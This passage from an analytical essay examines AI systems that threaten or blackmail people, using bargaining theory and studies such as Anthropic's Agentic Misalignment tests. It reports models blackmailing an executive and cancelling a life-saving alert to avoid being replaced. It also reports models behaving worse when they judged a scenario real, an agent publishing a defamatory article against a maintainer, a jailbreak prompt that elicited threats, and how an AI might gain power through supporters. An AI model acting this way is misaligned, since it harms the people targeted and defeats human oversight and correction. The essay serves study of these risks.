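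Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI and humanity, and argues that sudden jumps in ability would make conflict especially likely. Fearon found that rational opponents may still be able to reach a deal when power shifts gradually. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring a weapon that would have changed the balance of power.

He also explains why people and AIs would find it hard to bargain over an off switch. An AI is stronger without its off switch than with it, so any deal about the switch changes the balance of power between them. Yielding to a demand to be left running likewise changes the target's calculation, because it makes the AI more likely to gain power. Suppose yielding would double the AI's chance of gaining power from 5 to 10 per cent, and a powerful AI would have a 4 per cent chance of harming the target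 even after he had obeyed. Then *r* is 0.004 and *q* is still 0.005, so by yielding he gives up 20 to reduce his expected loss by 1.

An AI clever enough to gain great power would probably foresee this reaction and keep quiet until it was ready. The threat is therefore some evidence that the sender won't gain that power. It is weaker evidence if the AI, like Kyle's, was about to be deleted anyway.

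### When switching it off isn't easy

The target may not be able to act first. Goldstein notes that in a war, data centres may stand inside cities, where an attack on them could kill many people. Shutting down an AI without force can still be slow and expensive. Customers may depend on the model, its developer may not want to lose the income, and somebody else may have a copy. If the AI threatens that a successor will punish the target, switching off the AI that made the threat may not be enough, although the target then has more reason to doubt that anyone will punish him.

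In the first example, the target expected to lose 5 by refusing. If he would lose only 3 by shutting down the AI, and this would remove the danger, he should do so. If he would lose 30, he should refuse the demand and leave the AI running, because he would lose less by refusing, or even by yielding, than by shutting it down. But if a thousand people face the same threat, their expected losses add up to 5,000, and they would gain a great deal by shutting down the AI and sharing the loss from doing so.

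The people who could shut down an AI may still fail to act. Schelling described a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. They could overpower him together, but nobody wants to be among the first six. Goldstein uses the example to suggest making it harder for AIs to coordinate against people, but people may have the same difficulty coordinating against an AI. They may also disagree about whether it is dangerous. Goldstein expects many people to keep assuming that AIs will never be more than docile servants. Someone who thinks so has no reason to obey the threat and won't support a shutdown either.

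### When belief creates the power

The best argument for taking a claim of future power seriously is that people's expectations can make it come true. An AI without physical means becomes powerful if enough people work for it, and people may work for it because they expect others to.

Suppose the AI threatens 100 people who all start with the earlier estimates, which give it a 5 per cent chance of gaining power with no supporters. Each supporter adds 0.375 percentage points. With 40 supporters the chance is 20 per cent, and the expected punishment for refusing, 20% × 10% × 1,000, equals the loss from yielding. So each person sides with the AI only if at least 40 others do.

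| People siding with the AI | Others whom each supporter sees | Others whom each non-supporter sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | nobody joins |
| 30 | 29 | 30 | supporters leave until none remain |
| 40 | 39 | 40 | depends on who moves first |
| 41 | 40 | 41 | everyone else joins |
| 100 | 99 | – | nobody leaves |

The group can settle at either 0 or 100 supporters, and in either case nobody wants to change sides alone. The people and the AI are the same in both cases, and only people's expectations of each other differ. If they all expect the others to refuse, the AI has a 5 per cent chance of gaining power and refusing is sensible. If they all expect the others to join, each person expects 99 other supporters, the AI's chance is about 42 per cent, and the expected loss from refusing is 42.

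The AI therefore has to change what people expect one another to do. A private message to Kyle can't change this much, because he doesn't know who else received one or believed it. A public event, such as an attack that everybody hears about, would work better because each person would know that the others had heard about it too. But people who would rather shut the AI down would also hear about it, and their numbers can grow in the same way.

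In most places an AI would start with no supporters, so it would have to convince each of 41 people, at about the same time, that the other 40 were convinced. Some would probably join for other reasons, such as money or devotion, which would leave fewer people to convince. Supporters who joined only because they expected the AI to win may leave as soon as they expect it to lose.

When all 100 people join, nobody is left to punish, so they never find out whether the AI would have punished anyone who refused. The 10 per cent in the calculation can therefore be badly wrong without anyone noticing. If everyone realised that the AI would never punish anybody, the outcome with 100 supporters would no longer hold, however powerful they had made the AI.

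### "Sydney" and "SupremacyAGI"

Two of the best-known grand threats came from Microsoft's chatbots, and neither won followers through fear. In February 2023, the Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the message. He posted a recording online. Like von Hagen, most people who wrote about the chatbot's threats treated them as a curiosity or a worrying sign about future systems, not as orders. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Some users protested and called on Microsoft to "free Sydney" out of fondness for the chatbot rather than fear.

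A year later, users found a prompt that made the chatbot, now renamed Copilot, play an all-powerful AI called SupremacyAGI. The prompt was a complaint that the law now required people to worship SupremacyAGI. Copilot told some users that it controlled every device connected to the internet and would punish anyone who refused to worship it. Users shared the replies as jokes. Microsoft blamed an exploit and added safeguards.

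In these replies, the chatbot claimed to be powerful already, so a user could test the claim by checking whether his phone still worked normally. He had also supplied the story himself. If the chatbot claimed only that it would rule one day, the claim would be harder to disprove, but it would give him even less reason to obey now.

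## What have tests and incidents shown about threats made by AI systems?

The Bing chatbot and Copilot threatened people they had no means of hurting. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which produced the email to Kyle, tested what models do when they have the means. The researchers gave each model access to a damaging secret and counted how often the model used it.

### How often did models blackmail Kyle?

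The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) explains that in some versions of the test, the model had a goal, such as promoting American industry, that its planned replacement wouldn't share. Some versions included emails showing that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks that without this information, many of the models would have tried persuasion first.

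Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. None of the models blackmailed anyone in control runs, where they didn't face replacement, so the blackmail seems to have been a response to their situation rather than a general tendency to make threats.

Reassuring the model didn't reliably help. In some runs, Claude Opus 4 learned that its replacement would have the same priorities, but it wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't verify this. The AI also had no more reason to trust Kyle's promises than he had to trust that it would stay silent.

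A run counted as blackmail if the model sent the threat. Nobody played Kyle, so the study doesn't show whether a real executive would have cancelled the wipe. The rates also don't measure *w*, the chance that the AI would expose him after he refused. With the earlier figures, Kyle should yield if *w* is above 0.25, but *w* could be zero even if the model threatened him in every run.

The rates also don't show how often models bluff. Every model in the blackmail scenario had found a real secret and could send email, so all of them were capable of carrying out a threat. To estimate *b*, the share of incapable AIs that threaten anyway, researchers would have to remove the evidence of the affair from the inbox and count how often the model still claimed to know something damaging. If it did so as often as when the evidence was there, a vague threat would give Kyle no evidence about what the AI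 had found.

Another scenario comes closer to testing willingness to do harm. Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Salib reports that the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 94 per cent of the time. But Kyle's death would have stopped the model's replacement, whereas exposing his affair after he had refused might have gained it nothing. A model that let him die to save itself therefore wouldn't necessarily have carried out a threat to expose him.

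### Did they think it was real?

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

Salib concludes that models able to tell tests from the real world would behave worse in the real world. The worry is reasonable, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers didn't choose which runs the model would believe were real. A model already inclined towards blackmail may be less likely to voice doubts about the scenario. Its written statements about its beliefs may also be unreliable evidence of why it acted.

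This gap makes any later fall in blackmail rates harder to interpret. A model with the same blackmail rates as Claude Opus 4, both when it suspects a test and when it believes the situation is real, would blackmail in about 31 per cent of runs if it suspected a test half the time. If it suspected a test nine times out of ten, the overall rate would drop to about 11 per cent, even though the model would be just as likely to blackmail when it believed the situation was real.

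### Do newer models still do it?

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). However, Anthropic chose not to give full results for these scenarios in its report on Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Because the model often wrote that it was being tested, Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

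These two statements are compatible, but the second weakens the first. Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain a blackmail rate of zero by itself, because Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in some of the runs it believed were tests. It could explain much of the fall if newer models recognise the scenario as a test more reliably and respond more strongly when they do.

There is better evidence that training made a difference. Anthropic believes the tendency to blackmail came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Later safety training mostly used conversations in which the model had no tools, and it failed to discourage blackmail in an agent that could send emails. This fits the earlier suggestion that models may learn blackmailers' habits from human writing.

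The company then tried several remedies. Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Examples in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well with far less data. Because these examples looked much less like the test, it is less likely that the model had merely learned to pass it.

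A model that passes a blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios like those in the test, but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The company also says it can't yet rule out that its models would choose to do something catastrophic on their own.

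In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), another group repeated the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test with several models and found no harmful action in 48 responses. The group had hoped to measure whether a way of prompting models to reason about ethics reduced blackmail. Because no blackmail occurred, they concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The sample was also small. If each response had a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, all 48 would still be harmless about 9 per cent of the time.

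*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a less reassuring result with a larger set of new scenarios. It tested ten models in 35 workplace situations, with 25 responses to each. The scenarios hid both the danger to the AI and its chance to misbehave within ordinary tasks, and avoided urgent deadlines like Kyle's. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did.

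Zhang and colleagues counted many kinds of misconduct, including deception, sabotage and evading safety controls. Coercing people was only part of one of their seven categories, so their results don't provide a new blackmail rate. The results do show that models available in 2026 still differ widely, so the 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 is a poor guide to what another model will do. The target of an anonymous message may not know which model wrote it.

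### The agent that punished first

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human to understand any new code. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the agent presented invented details as facts.

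He didn't accept the code. The agent later apologised, though it went on submitting changes to other projects.

Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into giving way and connects it with blackmail. The article put pressure on him, but it wasn't a threat in the sense used here, because the agent published it without first telling him how he could avoid it. Giving in afterwards would have protected him only if it had led the agent to withdraw the article or stopped it from writing more. The agent did publish a second post about the dispute. But the harm already done by the first post counts equally in the decision rule whether the target yields or refuses.

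We can learn more about willingness from this case. When a person refused an agent's code, the agent responded by harming that person, although this didn't get the code accepted. Someone who later receives a real threat from a similar agent could reasonably raise their estimate of *w*.

Such an attack could also build a reputation for punishing rejection, because the request, the rejection and the punishment were all public. The agent was submitting code to many projects, so *n*, the number of later targets, was large, and writing an article took it very little effort. Its apology worked against that reputation, since other maintainers could see that it had backed down. Neither Shambaugh nor the press reports on the case mention anyone approving its code out of fear.

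#### Who was behind it?

It wasn't clear at first whether the agent had acted on its own. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on their computers. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that its owner could easily have told it to.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that no human was typing everything, but an owner could have sent one instruction and left it running.

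The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. He said he gave the agent little guidance and told it to act more professionally when it informed him of the negative reactions. He didn't explain why he left it running for six more days. Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned, but the evidence for this depends heavily on the account of the operator, who has reason to avoid blame.

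The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not be intimidated by humans or other AIs. It also contained instructions not to be nasty or leak private information. The Decoder notes that the file had none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

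An instruction never to back down resembles a commitment and takes a few seconds to write. Schelling's man on the porch needed bloodshot eyes to convince people that he was reckless, whereas an operator could publish a file like this one for targets to read. The file would still be weak proof of commitment, because the operator could rewrite it after a target had read it. In this case, the file also invited the agent to change it, and the operator was switching between models from different companies, so a target couldn't have judged the agent by any one model's record.

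#### Why the attack failed

Shambaugh describes himself as unusually well prepared. He already knew that the author was an AI, so he didn't read the article as the work of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. The same words from an unknown human might have frightened him more. He had also removed his personal details from online databases, and he had the time and skill to spend hours that day drafting his own account.

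He thinks the attack would have worked on the right person. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder, so the article did some damage even though readers knew an AI had written it. Someone with a secret or a less secure job might have had more to fear, especially if the agent had made its demand before publishing.

An investor has said that a workplace agent blackmailed an employee who obstructed it, but this story is unverified.

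### How do people respond to a program that extorts them?

People have played against extortionate programs in the laboratory, though these programs used actions instead of words. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by exploiting the other. Some participants played against an extortionate program and others against a generous one.

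The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described such strategies in 2012. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. The program cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in the previous round. With the right probabilities, it can ensure that its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does, whatever the partner does.

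| What the partner does | Program's average per round | Partner's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Never cooperates | 1 | 1 |

The partner earns most by always cooperating, even though the program takes three-quarters of the gain. If he stops cooperating altogether, he loses 0.91 a round and the program loses 2.73, so the program has more to lose than he does.

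In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, the extortionate programs earned more than each person they played against. But those people refused to cooperate fully, which reduced the programs' earnings even more than their own. As a result, the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones.

Extortion did better under some conditions in a later study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, which also paired people with computer programs. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one when the game lasted long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once people had learned how their opponent behaved, they cooperated with both kinds of program at similar rates.

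One explanation is that people punish unfairness partly to teach the other side a lesson or because they resent it, and both reasons are weaker against a machine that follows a fixed rule. If so, a target may be less likely to defy an AI out of anger than they would a human blackmailer. But the result appeared only when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer, so it doesn't show how much that knowledge matters by itself.

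These experiments also remove most of the doubts that a threat usually raises. The program can reduce its partner's earnings and always follows its rule, and the partner can learn the result of each choice by trying it. Kyle, by contrast, gets one decision and no practice rounds. The experiments therefore show how people react to pressure whose consequences they have experienced, but not when they believe a threat they have just read.

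No published experiment seems to have tested whether people yield to a threat from an AI, and the known incidents provide little evidence. Von Hagen wasn't frightened, and Shambaugh rejected the code. In AISI's tests, a maintainer also rejected code after an agent invented reviewers to apply pressure. None of the three was protecting a secret, and people who give in to blackmail have good reason not to tell anyone.

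Researchers could study whether people believe an AI's threats by using small sums of money. They could give participants a £10 bonus, then have an AI threaten to cancel it unless they handed over £2 of their other earnings. Someone who cared only about money should pay if he thought that paying lowered the chance of losing the bonus by more than 20 percentage points. Researchers could tell some participants that a person had sent the demand, to test whether the sender's identity mattered. They could show others that the AI had access to the payment system, to test how much proof of its means mattered.

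### What happens when an AI threatens another AI?

The target of a threat may itself be an AI, since companies and individuals have begun to let agents negotiate for them. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of agents arrange a meeting for their users and instructed one agent in each pair to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, that agent also had tools for imposing penalties. The other agent could see these penalties in system alerts, so it had evidence that the threatener could act.

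Agents told to negotiate fairly got their preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs. All three kinds of pressure raised that share but also led to many failed negotiations.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | No deal | Another slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 28.8% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 1.8% |

The 44.7 per cent is an upper bound, because the researchers stopped these negotiations after eight turns instead of twelve, and some might still have reached a deal.

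Coercion left almost no room for compromise. The researchers gave the first agent 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a costly slot or no meeting. An agent that was certain to get an acceptable slot by compromising would score 0.5, while coercion would average about 0.54, based on the results. If a missed meeting scored slightly worse than a costly slot, say −0.2, coercion would average about 0.45, and the agent would do better to compromise.

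How much an agent gained also depended on its opponent. Coercion improved the first agent's score in nine of the 18 model pairings and lowered it in seven. Most of the failed negotiations had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. Smith and colleagues found that targets like this one tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in, and that the first agent often held out for its preferred slot and got nothing. Because each of the three targets faced the same number of negotiations, at least two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.6's must have ended without a meeting for it to account for most of the failures.

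Offering a compromise protected the target from the worst slot but left both users without a meeting. A human negotiator could ask his employer whether the meeting mattered more than the principle of not giving in to threats. An agent that can't ask its user may resist a threat the user would have preferred to give in to, or give in to one the user would have resisted.

The 53.5 per cent figure measures the effect of the instruction to coerce, not the success rate of threats. Some of the agents given that instruction hardly ever threatened. Across all the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All of these threats came in the scheduling negotiations and warned of a negative review or report. An agent told to coerce may also bargain harder in other ways.

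In the paper's other tests of coercion, one agent sought another's approval for a flawed request. Coercion had weaker and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception, and targets that refused usually pointed out the threat and disregarded it.

Models have also threatened one another in simulated wars. Smith and colleagues cite several studies, including Payne (2026), in which models both made threats and acted on them. That is some evidence of willingness, but playing a head of state may call for retaliation, so it doesn't follow that the same model would retaliate as an office assistant.

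### Can models recognise a pointless threat?

An AI that negotiates for someone should at least be able to ignore a threat that would do no harm. While working on a way to make threats less damaging, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues came across evidence that some models can't (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026).

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent. He can give the agent a surrogate goal, which makes it treat something harmless to him as if it were the original danger. For example, the agent could consider Alice burning $100 of her own money to be as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she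 carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

The scheme works only if Alice believes the agent has this goal. She also gains nothing by switching to the harmless threat, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. Kyle can't protect himself this way, because he can't choose to fear a burning banknote as much as losing his marriage.

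The researchers wrote three versions of each of 101 scenarios, one with a harmful threat, one with a threat to burn money, and one with a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the second version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. A typical pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

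Asking a model to adopt the surrogate goal didn't work well. Training the model on examples or splitting the task into three separate steps worked much better. In the three-step version, the model first decided whether a message contained a threat against the surrogate goal. If so, the model rewrote the threat as the corresponding harmful one, then answered that version without seeing the original. The three-step version also changed the model's behaviour least in other situations.

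In preliminary tests, before giving the models any surrogate goal, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. Other models seemed never to give in. The researchers had to add instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to stop them from giving in to pointless threats, so the behaviour in their main results partly reflects those instructions.

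They suggest that the models' training text contained very few pointless threats. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread, he probably knows that the other person wants to prevent it. A model that has learned from such stories may expect people to give in to anything presented as a threat. Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it.

In the decision rule, a pointless threat has an *H* of zero, so (*q* − *r*) × *H* is zero however credible the threat is, and the target should refuse if yielding has any downside for him. A model that makes concessions to stop someone from baking pizzas has failed a much easier test than judging whether a threat is a bluff. If companies relied on such a model to answer their correspondence, anyone could extract concessions from them without leverage.

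The researchers name GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4 as the models, and did some of the training in April 2024, so current models may do better. The experiment also tested only whether a model could tell a harmful threat from a harmless one, not whether it could tell if the sender was able to carry out the threat. To test that, researchers could give a model two versions of a threat to publish stolen files, identical except that one includes a passage that only someone holding the files could quote.
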